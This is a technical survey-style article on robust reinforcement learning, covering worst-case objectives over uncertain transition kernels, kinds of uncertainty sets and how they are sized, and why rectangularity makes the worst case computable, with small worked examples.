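# Robust reinforcement learning when the transition dynamics are uncertain: worst-case objectives, uncertainty sets and what they cost to compute

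## Decision processes, transition kernels and the worst-case objective

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a rule for choosing actions by trial and error, adjusting the rule to increase its total reward. Robust reinforcement learning seeks a rule that also works when the environment responds to actions differently than it did in training. Designers choose a set of possible responses beforehand and judge the rule by how well it does under the worst one. The idea has roots in operations research, where planners work with probabilities estimated from past records, and in robust control, where engineers design controllers for machines whose physics they know only approximately.

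### A decision process with three states

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a transition kernel P, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities do not depend on earlier states or actions.

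The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) give an example small enough to solve by hand. It has a start state, a good state and a bad state. In the start state, action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and to the bad state with probability 1 − p, and action 2 swaps these probabilities. The good and bad states always lead back to the start state. Leaving the good state gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0.

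A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Its value function gives, for each state, the expected sum of discounted rewards when the process begins there. Suppose a policy reaches the good state with probability q at each visit to the start. Every second step then brings an expected reward of q, so

$$v(\text{start}) = q\,(\gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\dots)=\frac{\gamma q}{1-\gamma^2},$$

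which is about 4.74q when γ = 0.9. If p = 0.6, the best policy always takes action 1, and the start state is worth 2.84.

Larger problems need a general method, and the usual one is the Bellman update. It begins with any guess $v_0$ of the values and replaces it again and again by

$$v_{k+1}(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v_k(s')\big].$$

For each action, the update averages the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, then keeps the highest average. Starting from zero in the example, the successive values of the start state are 0, 0.54, 0.54 and 0.98, and they rise towards 2.84.

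The updates converge because each one brings any two guesses closer together. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their averages over next states also differ by at most d, because the weights sum to one. Multiplying by γ reduces that bound to γd, and picking the best action cannot widen the gap. Each update therefore multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, whatever the first guess was. In the example, 56 updates from zero guarantee an error below 0.01; with γ = 0.99, the same bound requires about 800. Once the values have converged, the maximising action in each state gives an optimal policy. With a known kernel, there is therefore always an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state, without randomising.

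### How the kernel can be wrong

All of this assumes that P is known. In practice, the planner estimates it from records or builds it into a simulator, and the result is called the nominal kernel. Suppose the planner tries action 1 ten times, reaches the good state six times, and sets p = 0.6. If the true p is 0.4, the planner would still get six or more successes in ten trials about one time in six. With this estimate, the planner always takes action 1, expecting 2.84 but getting 1.89, when action 2 would have given 2.84.

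Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, wrote that planners commonly ignored statistical errors in the estimate and optimised as if it were exact, at the risk of a serious loss in performance. *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010) likewise attributes the frequent gap between a strategy's actual performance and its designer's expectations to unavoidable errors in the model. The practice persists in newer work. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) observes that methods for learning a policy from a dataset typically plan with a single learned model of the dynamics and so ignore the uncertainty about that model.

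More data would help a planner with ten trials, but less so if the data came from a system other than the one the policy will control. Real trials on a robot are expensive, so engineers train in simulation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, describes the significant drop in performance that can follow when the policy moves to the machine (the "sim-to-real gap"). Machines also change after engineers have measured them. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pendulum whose kernel is determined by its mass and the length of its rod. As the rod wears, it may lose mass or stretch. A robot arm's dynamics change faster, when it picks up a heavier load than usual.

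In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for current methods, using 17 robust algorithms and 273 kinds and strengths of perturbation. The robust algorithms did better than standard ones on average, but both groups deteriorated markedly as the perturbations grew. The perturbations included faulty observations and delays as well as altered dynamics, so the overall figure does not isolate the effect of changed kernels.

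### The worst-case objective

The robust approach replaces the single nominal kernel by an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$, a set of kernels that the designer considers plausible. Usually it contains every kernel within some distance, the radius, of the nominal one. The objective is then

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The minimum is the robust value of the policy π, which is its expected discounted return under the worst kernel in the set. Maximizing over policies gives the policy with the highest robust value.

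For the planner with six successes in ten, the textbook 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9. Taking that interval as the uncertainty set gives these expected returns:

| Choice in the start state | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 (nominal) | p = 0.9 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1.42 | 2.84 | 4.26 | 1.42 |
| Always action 2 | 3.32 | 1.89 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Toss a fair coin | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |

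The robust choice is to toss a coin. No policy can guarantee more, because p = 0.5 lies in the set and makes the two actions equally good. So randomising can be the best protection against an unknown kernel, although it is never necessary with a known one. But if the estimate of 0.6 was right, tossing a coin gives up 0.47 of expected return. This is the usual complaint against the worst-case approach. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), among others, find in *ADARL* that it often produces overly conservative policies. A planner with a thousand trials would have a much narrower interval that excluded 0.5, and would take action 1.

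The objective is often described as a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an opponent called nature, knowing the policy, picks the kernel that minimizes its return. This is a way to describe the minimum and doesn't assume that the environment is hostile. In Grand-Clément's basic version, nature chooses one kernel before the process starts and keeps it, while the policy may depend on everything that has happened so far. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, compare this with a version in which nature may change the kernel at every step. They considered the fixed kernel a better match for statistical estimates, but that game seemed hard to solve, so they solved the version with changing kernels. Nature can do at least as well when it may change the kernel, so a return that a policy guarantees against a changing kernel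 also holds against a fixed one, though this guarantee may be lower than necessary.

If the true kernel lies in the uncertainty set, a policy's expected return is at least its robust value. When the set comes from data, this lower bound holds with at least the set's confidence level. Wiesemann and colleagues built their 2013 paper, also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, on this idea. They use past observations to construct a region that contains the true parameters with probability 1 − β, then find the policy with the best worst-case return over that region.

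The worst-case value is a lower bound only for kernels in the uncertainty set. For an arbitrary set, even computing the robust value of one given policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Most of the literature therefore works with sets that allow a robust Bellman update, which replaces the expected next value with its minimum over the set.

### Unknown kernels, random outcomes and noisy sensors

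Even if the planner knew that p = 0.6, action 1 would still end in the bad state with probability 0.4. More trials narrow the interval for p but don't reduce this randomness. Iyengar follows a convention from decision analysis, using "uncertainty" for random quantities with known probabilities and "ambiguity" for probabilities that are themselves unknown. Researchers in robust reinforcement learning don't follow this convention and use both "uncertainty set" and "ambiguity set" for the set of possible kernels.

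The worst-case objective gives a floor on the expected return, so a single run can still fall well below it through bad luck. Avoiding unlucky runs under a known kernel is a different objective, usually called risk aversion, but *Robust Reinforcement Learning* reports proofs that certain risk-averse objectives are equivalent to worst-case objectives over kernels.

Noise in observations leaves the transition kernel unchanged. If a sensor misreports the angle of a robot's joint, the joint still moves as it did before, but the policy acts on wrong information. The review therefore separates methods that distort observations from those that alter the transition probabilities, and has further categories for corrupted actions and external forces. Protecting against one kind of change does not automatically protect against another. Chen and colleagues also found that the kind of change a method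 was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well.

### From operations research to neural networks

The worst-case, or max-min, objective dates back at least to *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973), in which Satia and Lave gave versions of policy iteration (a method that alternately evaluates a policy and improves it) for finite problems with discounted rewards. They also treated an optimistic max-max case and a Bayesian one, in which the planner holds a probability distribution over kernels. In *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (1994), White and Eldeib described the possible next-state distributions for each state and action by a finite number of linear inequalities, which can express both confidence limits and verbal statements about what is likely.

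Iyengar objected that this earlier work did not explain how to construct the sets from data, and that solving the robust problem took at least an order of magnitude more effort than solving the ordinary one. His own paper, which circulated from 2002 and appeared in 2005, built the sets from statistical confidence regions and spelled out an independence condition, rectangularity, under which the ordinary theory carries over. He acknowledged that Nilim and El Ghaoui had reached the computational results independently, but argued that their early report had not justified the robust form of the Bellman equation. Their 2005 paper, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, supplied a duality proof and concluded that for suitable sets robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". In its path-planning example, the robust strategy had a much better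 worst-case expected travel time than the ordinary optimal strategy, even with only a crude guess at the size of the uncertainty.

That conclusion applies to finite problems in which the planner can store the nominal kernel and go through every state. Much of the later work tries to remove one or both of these requirements. Some methods learn from samples. For instance, the method in *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) stores one set of numbers per state-action pair instead of a whole next-state distribution. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, that means on the order of ten thousand entries instead of ten million. Other work uses neural networks and simulated robots, where the states are continuous and cannot be listed. There, designers often train a second network to act as nature and search for damaging dynamics.

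### Two meanings of "oracle"

Papers in this field often describe a method as needing an oracle or as "oracle-free", but "oracle" has two unrelated meanings that are easy to confuse.

In the theoretical literature, an oracle is usually a worst-case solver, a routine assumed to solve the minimisation over kernels exactly. Yang and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming such a routine when there usually is none in practice. Their method "does not require an oracle" because it approaches the minimum by small gradient steps on sampled transitions. Liu, Wang and Xu (2024), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, keep the solver but reduce the number of calls from the order of K, the number of training episodes, to a number that grows only with the logarithm of K.

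Zouitine and colleagues use "oracle" to mean access to the parameters. Their Oracle-TC policy receives the current state and the true physical parameters of the environment, such as the pendulum's current mass and rod length. Stacked-TC replaces the parameters with the previous state and action, which give some information about them, and the plain version receives only the current state. The convergence guarantee covers only Oracle-TC, which engineers often cannot use because they have no direct measurement of parameters such as wear on a real machine.

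All three variants use a learned adversary, rather than an exact solver, to search for the worst case, so even Oracle-TC is oracle-free in Yang and colleagues' sense. A policy that is oracle-free in the other sense, meaning that it acts without knowing the parameters, may still have needed a simulator in which an adversary could read and change them during training.

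## How uncertainty sets are defined and sized

The worst-case guarantee covers only the transition kernels in the uncertainty set, so the designer has to decide what kinds of error the set allows and how large they can be. Most designers choose a distance between probability distributions and limit how far each state-action pair's next-state distribution can be from the nominal one.

A small example shows how much the choice of distance matters. A cart drives along a corridor marked in metres from 0 to 10, with a flight of stairs at metre 10. When the cart drives forward from metre 3, the nominal distribution $\hat P$ gives probability 0.9 to metre 4, 0.1 to staying at metre 3, and zero to the stairs. The table gives the highest probability that nature can assign to the stairs when the radius is 0.05.

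| Type of set | Condition on the next-state distribution P | Highest probability of the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $\lvert P(s')-\hat P(s')\rvert\le 0.05$ for every $s'$ | 0.05 |
| Total variation (half the L1 distance) | $\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\lvert P(s')-\hat P(s')\rvert\le 0.05$ | 0.05 |
| L2 | $\sqrt{\sum_{s'}(P(s')-\hat P(s'))^2}\le 0.05$ | 0.041 |
| Contamination | $P=0.95\,\hat P+0.05\,Q$ for any distribution $Q$ | 0.05 |
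| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | $\sum_{s'}P(s')\ln\frac{P(s')}{\hat P(s')}\le 0.05$ | 0 |
| Chi-square | $\sum_{s'}\frac{(P(s')-\hat P(s'))^2}{\hat P(s')}\le 0.05$ | 0 |
| Wasserstein | moving $\hat P$ onto $P$ costs at most 0.05 metres | 0.008 |
| One test function | mean position changes by at most 0.05 metres | 0.395 |

A radius of 0.05 means something different in each row, so *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026), which covers four of these families, sets a separate radius for each. Theorems don't automatically carry over between families either, and *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) warns that results for other sets may not apply to KL sets.

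### Lists of models and probability intervals

The simplest uncertainty set is a finite list of kernels, for instance one from each of several experts or fitted models. Nature picks one, and the system can move only to next states that the chosen kernel allows.

When the uncertainty set is a short list of kernels, an agent can sometimes infer from what it observes which kernel it faces. Grand-Clément shows this with the three-state example from the previous section, when p is known to be either 0 or 1. Tossing a coin at every visit to the start state guarantees 2.37 (with γ = 0.9). A better policy guarantees 4.29 by tossing the coin once, observing whether that led to the good or the bad state, and then always taking the action that leads to the good state. One observation would reveal much less if p could lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9.

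Interval sets give each next state a lower and an upper probability, and nature may choose any values within these bounds that sum to one. Nature can give positive probability to any next state whose upper bound is above zero. Researchers in formal verification often use these sets to prove statements such as "the robot reaches its target with probability at least 0.9". Some of these statements depend on whether a transition is possible at all. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) explains that an interval from zero to a positive number lets nature remove a transition between states. Many methods therefore assume that the possible next states are known, and replace a lower bound of zero with a tiny positive number.

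White and Eldeib (1994) used sets defined by linear inequalities, which include intervals as a special case. Ou and Bi (2024) criticise such sets in their review, *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, because they can represent statistical uncertainty very badly and so produce excessively conservative policies.

### Balls that let probability go anywhere

The L1 distance adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities. Total variation is half of that, so a total variation radius of σ is an L1 radius of 2σ (Zhong and Ye, 2026, *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*). The total variation radius is the most probability that nature can move from some next states to others, so at a radius of one, the set contains every distribution.

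Nature can move this probability to any state, however implausible. In the example, it sends the cart to the stairs 5% of the time, although no cart covers seven metres in one step. A weighted L1 ball can reduce the problem by giving more weight to changes in the probabilities of selected next states, but someone has to choose the weights. L1 balls remain popular because they are easy to construct from sample counts and the resulting robust problems are quick to solve.

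An L2 ball also allows any next state, but because the changes are squared, many small ones add less distance than a few large ones with the same total. Taking 0.1 of probability evenly from 100 next states and giving it evenly to 100 others is an L2 distance of 0.014, while moving the same 0.1 between two states is a distance of 0.14. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) lists L1, L2 and KL balls among the typical choices, with a separate radius for each state-action pair.

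A contamination set contains every mixture that gives weight 1 − R to the nominal distribution and weight R to an arbitrary one. A fraction R of transitions can therefore follow any distribution, while the rest follow the nominal kernel, which suits occasional faults of unknown kind. The set lies inside the total variation ball of radius R and is somewhat smaller, since each next state keeps at least a fraction 1 − R of its nominal probability. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (2025) describes contamination sets as well suited to model-free learning, including online learning while the nominal kernel is still changing with new data. The same paper uses elliptic sets to model how a trader's own orders move prices.

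### KL and chi-square balls

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the nominal one. If a next state has nominal probability zero and the new distribution gives it positive probability, the divergence is infinite, so a KL ball of any finite radius excludes that distribution. Chi-square balls, which measure squared changes relative to the nominal probabilities, exclude it too. Around the cart's nominal distribution, nature can raise the chance of staying at metre 3 from 0.10 to about 0.21 in the KL ball and 0.17 in the chi-square ball, but it cannot give any probability to the stairs or even to metre 5.

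A KL ball around a deterministic simulator contains only the simulator's own transitions, however large the radius, so the robust problem is the same as the ordinary, non-robust one. For example, if driving forward always takes the cart to metre 4 in the simulator, every model in the ball also takes it to metre 4, whether the radius is 0.05 or 50.

This restriction is sometimes useful. With a small enough KL radius, every distribution in the set has exactly the nominal support (the next states with positive nominal probability), so nature cannot remove any route between states. In the example, removing the outcome "stay at metre 3" would require a KL divergence of ln(1/0.9), or 0.105, which is more than the radius of 0.05. Total variation and Wasserstein balls can move probability outside the nominal support, so *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs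 separate proofs for the different sets.

Reversing the order of the two distributions in the formula, so that the average is over the nominal probabilities, would let nature give the stairs a probability of almost 5%. This form corresponds to a likelihood region, the set of kernels under which the observed data would be nearly as likely as under the best-fitting kernel. Such a region allows for states that are possible but never appeared in the records.

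In continuous spaces, another difficulty is that KL cannot compare a discrete distribution with a continuous one, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering* (2025) points out. A nominal distribution made of recorded samples is discrete, while the true distribution of a robot's next position is usually continuous, so the true distribution would lie outside every KL ball around the nominal one. Smoothing the nominal distribution first avoids this, but the set then depends on the smoothing.

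### Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart the states are. It considers every plan for turning the nominal distribution into the new one, multiplies each amount of probability moved by the distance it travels, and takes the cheapest total:

$$W_1(\hat P,P)=\min_{\Pi\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}\Pi(i,j)\,d(i,j),$$

where Π(i, j) is the probability moved from state i to state j, and the plan must start from $\hat P$ and end at P.

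The stairs are 6 metres from metre 4, so a budget of 0.05 metres lets nature move about 0.8% of the probability there. With squared distances, the same number would allow only 0.14%. If positions are continuous, nature can instead shift the whole distribution by five centimetres, the sort of error a slipping wheel causes. All this still works when the nominal model is a deterministic simulator. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard construction, which puts a ball around the nominal distribution of each state-action pair. It also describes a method by Abdullah and colleagues that limits the expected distance, so that smaller errors in some places can offset a larger one elsewhere.

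The designer has to choose how to measure distance between states, and for a robot that may mean deciding how many degrees of joint angle equal one metre per second of speed. One option is to measure distance by the difference in the states' values. In *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information*, Awad, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use a version of this, where moving probability between states of similar value counts as a small change and moving it between states of very different value counts as a large one. A slightly different robot position then matters little if it barely affects the task.

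### Test functions

A designer may know averages better than whole distributions. A set can then require that the averages of certain test functions stay close to their nominal values:

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb E_P[f]-\mathbb E_{\hat P}[f]\big|\le\rho.$$

The left side is called an integral probability metric. This metric equals total variation if $\mathcal F$ contains all functions with values between 0 and 1. It equals the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ if $\mathcal F$ contains all functions whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between them. Awad and colleagues use a smaller class, a list of features of the next state. Their examples are known bounds on average velocity or energy dissipation.

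A set defined by only a few test functions can be very large. The cart's nominal mean position is 3.9 metres. If the set only requires the mean to be within 0.05 metres of this value, it includes a distribution that puts the cart at the stairs with probability 0.395 and at metre 0 otherwise. Adding the squared position as a second test function would rule out this distribution.

### Ranges of physical parameters

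Engineers often know what could be wrong with a simulator: the friction is uncertain, say, or the payload varies. They can then define the set by a range of parameters θ,

$$\mathcal P=\{P_\theta:\theta_{\min}\le\theta\le\theta_{\max}\}.$$

Nature can choose only next states that the simulator produces for some θ in the range. If the cart's motor may be 10% weaker or stronger than assumed, a one-metre move becomes 0.9 to 1.1 metres, so the cart cannot reach the stairs. Nature must also use the same motor strength in every state of the corridor. This makes the set realistic but harder to optimise over, as the next section explains.

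Replacing a parameter range with a ball of distributions can make the uncertainty set far too large. Two deterministic simulators that put the cart at 4.0 and 4.1 metres are at total variation distance one, the largest possible, because their outcomes never coincide. If a total variation ball centred on one simulator's distribution includes the other's, it therefore includes every distribution. The Wasserstein distance between the two is only 0.1 metres. Awad and colleagues derive both total variation and Wasserstein bounds from limits on friction, motor gain or payload, provided that the next-state distribution changes smoothly with these parameters. Deterministic motion in a continuous space does not meet this condition for total variation.

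A parameter range also leaves out faults that its parameters don't describe. For example, a range of masses doesn't cover a loose cable.

### Setting the radius from data

When the nominal kernel comes from counts, statistics can supply the radius. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the usual bound for L1 balls. For a problem with S states and A actions, and n recorded transitions from a given state-action pair, the set is

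$$\Big\{P:\ \lVert P-\hat P\rVert_1\le\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}\ln\tfrac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}\Big\}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, these sets contain the true next-state distributions of all state-action pairs at once. The lower bound on the return from the previous section then holds with at least the same probability. Writing $P^\ast$ for the true kernel and R(π, P) for the expected return of policy π under kernel P, this percentile guarantee is

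$$\Pr\Big[R(\pi,P^\ast)\ge\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)\Big]\ \ge\ \Pr\big[P^\ast\in\mathcal P\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

The guarantee holds even for a policy chosen with the same data, because it applies to all policies at once if the set contains the true kernel. Its probability is over the random dataset, whereas Bayesian versions treat the dataset as fixed and the kernel as random.

The planner's problem in the previous section has three states, two actions and six successes in ten trials. At 95% confidence the L1 radius is 1.17, so nature may move up to 0.59 of the probability. The chance of reaching the good state could be anything from 0.01 to 1, so the set is nearly useless. The textbook interval for the same ten trials ran from 0.3 to 0.9. The L1 bound is wider mainly because it uses a general inequality and covers all state-action pairs at once. With 1,000 trials and the same success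 rate, nature may move up to 0.059, so the chance of reaching the good state is between 0.54 and 0.66.

Because of the term $2^S$, larger problems need much more data. With 100 states and two actions, 1,000 samples of a state-action pair still let nature move 0.20 of the probability, and getting back to 0.059 takes about 11,300 samples. The number of samples needed for each pair grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. There are also more pairs, so the whole dataset has to grow with about the square of the number of states.

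Interval sets can bound each transition probability with exact binomial confidence limits. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) divides the permitted error δ equally among all S × A × S transition probabilities, so that the intervals all contain the true values with probability at least 1 − δ. If a state-action pair never appears in the data, its uncertainty set includes every possible next-state distribution.

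These bounds cover only sampling error. A million transitions from a simulator give an uncertainty set with a tiny radius around the simulator's dynamics, and the real robot's dynamics may well lie outside it.

Many designers choose the radius by hand. *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (2024) uses a KL ball with a preset threshold, on the grounds that the "true" uncertainty set is often unknown or ill-defined. Designers can also train with several radii and keep the policy that does best in test environments. Choosing the radius in these ways is often the only practical option for a simulated robot, but the resulting lower bound on the return has no stated probability of holding.

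### Why many small confidence sets make a cautious policy

Designers usually build one confidence set for each state-action pair and assume the worst transition probabilities in each set. The true kernel is very unlikely to be that bad everywhere at once. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, identify choosing the worst case state by state as a source of highly conservative policies.

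Suppose, as a rough example, that the return depends on 100 independent estimates, and that an error of one standard error in any of them changes the return by 1. Many of the errors cancel, so their total effect has a standard deviation of 10, and a 95% lower bound on the return lies about 16 below the estimate. If the designer instead wants 100 separate limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each limit must allow an error of about 3.3 standard errors. The worst case puts every error at its limit, so this bound is valid but lies about 330 below the estimate, twenty times further than necessary.

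Petrik and Russell add that a confidence region is a stronger condition than the return guarantee requires. It ensures that the robust update underestimates the true update for every possible value function, but the guarantee requires this only for the value function that the robust method finally computes.

They tested this with an action leading to five states with fixed values from 1 to 5. At 95% confidence, a correctly sized set should give an overestimate of the return for about 5% of datasets. Across 200 simulated datasets, the L1 sets above never did, and neither did Bayesian sets, which use the smallest ball that holds the required share of the posterior distribution (the distribution over kernels given the data). Both were therefore wider than necessary.

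### Attempts to shrink the set

Petrik and Russell's method fits the set to the value function. It builds a set that is safe for an initial value function, solves the robust problem, adds the resulting value function to a list, and rebuilds the set so that it is safe for the whole list. It stops when the set is already safe for the newest value function. In the five-state test it reached the intended 5%. In complete decision problems, including one about controlling an animal population, it gave tighter bounds than the other safe methods. Those bounds never overestimated the return, so some slack remained. The procedure may fail to stop, in which case it falls back on the plain Bayesian set.

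Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid constructing an explicit uncertainty set. Under the percentile criterion, the best policy is the one with the highest return that holds with probability 1 − δ, and finding it exactly is NP-hard. Their update draws transition kernels from the posterior and, for each action, takes a low quantile of the expected next value instead of the minimum over a ball. In their example, an action leads to one of three final states with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the average posterior probability of the −1 state is about 0.05. At 80% confidence, the best L1 ball guarantees a return of 0.025. They report 0.17 for the quantile, though an exact calculation gives about 0.15. They also prove that, in some directions, Bayesian balls can grow with the number of states while the sets implied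 by their update do not.

Known dependencies between the transition probabilities of different states can also rule out implausible kernels. Schnitzer and colleagues describe a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a message gets through varies by location, but always depends on the same two unknown reliabilities. An interval estimated at one location therefore restricts the reliabilities, and so the probabilities at all other locations, including those the rover has never visited. Combining these restrictions gives a smaller uncertainty set than the separate intervals do, at the same confidence level. The combined set is much harder to optimise over, so Schnitzer and colleagues enclose it in simpler sets, which loses some of the reduction in size.

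A designer who trains in a simulator usually centres the uncertainty set on the simulator's kernel, and needs a large radius if the real system is very different. Awad and colleagues instead estimate the real system's kernel from a small dataset collected on that system, and centre total variation balls on the estimate. For each state-action pair, the estimate is the distribution that makes the observed transitions most likely, subject to side information about how far the two systems can differ. This information may be a limit on their total variation or Wasserstein distance, on the difference between feature averages, or on the ratio between real and simulated probabilities. It may also be that certain physical parameters are the same in both systems.

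The last kind reduces the radius, which is proportional to $\sqrt{d_0/n}$, where $d_0$ is the number of parameters still unknown. Reducing four unknowns to two cuts the radius by about 30%, other things being equal. The general error bound is much weaker. If the estimate is off by at most ε in total variation for every state-action pair, the learned policy's worst-case value is within $4\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the best possible, for rewards between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, no return exceeds 10, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.025.

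The experiments were more encouraging. On CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, policies trained with estimate-centred sets of radius 0.1 did better in the target environment than the baselines. Policies from a simulator-centred set did poorly once its radius was large enough to cover the target. Sets that limited the probability ratio for each next state worked best. However, Awad and colleagues calculated the side information from the true target kernel, and in the best variant each limit was the true ratio plus one. An engineer would have to estimate these limits, and limits that were too tight would exclude the real system.

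## Why the links between states decide whether the problem can be solved

When the unknown is a physical parameter such as a robot's payload, the worst case cannot combine a heavy payload in one state with a light one in the next. The usual method of solving the problem one state at a time can fail when states are linked in this way.

A one-step problem adapted from Grand-Clément shows what goes wrong when the worst case is chosen separately for each state. One unknown probability p, anywhere between 0 and 1, governs two states, A and B. In A, the expected reward is 1 − p. In B, the planner can play safe for a reward of 0 or gamble for an expected reward of 2p − 1. The worst p for A is 1, which gives a reward of 0. The worst p for the gamble is 0, which gives −1, so in B the planner plays safe and also gets 0. The guaranteed reward calculated this way is therefore 0.

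Now suppose that the process starts in A or B with equal probability, and that the planner gambles half the time in B. The expected reward is

$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14,$$

whatever p is. The state-by-state calculation missed this because it assumed p = 1 in A and p = 0 in B, which no single kernel allows. The best action in B also depends on how likely the process was to start in A, so no policy is best for every starting distribution.

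### A worst case as hard as finding a round trip

Links can make it hard even to evaluate a policy that the planner has already fixed. Grand-Clément proves this with the Hamiltonian cycle problem, adapting an argument by Joel Goh and coauthors. The problem gives a map of n places and one-way roads, and asks whether some round trip visits every place exactly once. No known algorithm answers this efficiently for all maps. The proof turns the map into a decision process:

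1. Each place becomes a state with a single action, so the policy has nothing to decide.
2. Nature chooses the transition probabilities, but only along existing roads. The probabilities of leaving each state sum to one, as always. In addition, the probabilities of entering each state, added up over all the states they come from, must sum to one.
3. The process starts in a state s₀ and earns 1 whenever it is there and 0 elsewhere, so nature tries to keep it away from s₀ for as long as possible.

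The entry condition links the states, because nature can send the process to a state more often from one place only by sending it there less often from others. It also limits how long nature can keep the process away. In the long run, the process spends equal time in all the states that it can reach from s₀, so it returns to s₀ after at most n steps on average. If τ is the random number of steps until it returns, the expected discounted return is

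$$\frac{1}{1-\mathbb E[\gamma^\tau]}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}}.$$

The inequality holds because γ^τ is a convex function of τ, so variation in τ raises its average. The two sides are equal only if the process always returns after exactly n steps.

If a round trip exists, nature can follow it and reach this bound. The converse uses Birkhoff's theorem, by which any matrix that meets the entry and exit conditions is a mixture of permutations. Each permutation sends every place to one successor, dividing the map into separate loops. If any permutation in the mixture had a loop through s₀ with fewer than n places, the process would sometimes come back to s₀ early, and the return would exceed the bound. So if nature reaches the bound, the loop through s₀ in each permutation visits all n places and is a round trip. With four places and γ = 0.9, a round trip exists exactly when the worst-case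 return is 2.91.

An efficient method for computing worst-case returns would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, so the computation is NP-hard. It is NP-hard even for convex uncertainty sets, since the set in this proof is convex and defined by a few linear conditions. Without the entry condition, though, the worst case would be easy to compute, because nature could choose its best road out of each state separately. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, note that for general sets even approximating the worst-case return is NP-hard.

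### Sets without links between states

The standard remedy is to use sets that have no such links. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if nature chooses separately for every state, and (s,a)-rectangular if it chooses separately for every state-action pair:

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s}\mathcal P_s\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathcal P=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal P_{s,a}.$$

Here $\mathcal P_s$ contains the possible transition probabilities for all actions in state s together, and $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ contains those for action a alone. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. A set is s-rectangular exactly when, for any two kernels in it, combining the first one's probabilities in some states with the second one's in the rest always gives a kernel in the set.

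A separate ball around each state-action pair's nominal distribution gives an (s,a)-rectangular set. If one radius limits the combined deviation across all the actions in a state, the set is only s-rectangular. A set defined by a range of possible masses is usually neither. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives two more examples of sets that link transitions. One is a joint confidence region for all the transition probabilities, in which a large error in one probability leaves less room for errors in the others. The other is a model of patients whose genes and other characteristics affect many transitions at once.

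Rectangularity makes the worst case computable because it gives nature a Markov decision process of its own. Suppose the planner fixes a stationary policy, one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Nature's process has the same states, its "actions" in state s are the elements of $\mathcal P_s$, and its rewards are the planner's with the sign reversed. A policy for nature picks one element in each state. Because the set is a product, every such combination is a kernel in the set. Nature therefore has a choice that is worst for the planner from all starting states at once, and ordinary Bellman updates find it. The worst-case values satisfy

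$$v(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P_s}\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

To find the best policy as well, the planner maximises over the action probabilities in each state before taking this minimum.

### When a policy should remember what it has seen

Rectangularity alone doesn't ensure that a stationary policy is best, as the three-state example with p equal to 0 or 1 shows. Only the transitions out of the start state are uncertain, so the set is s-rectangular. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p, so a stationary policy that takes action 1 with probability x earns

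$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,\big[xp+(1-x)(1-p)\big].$$

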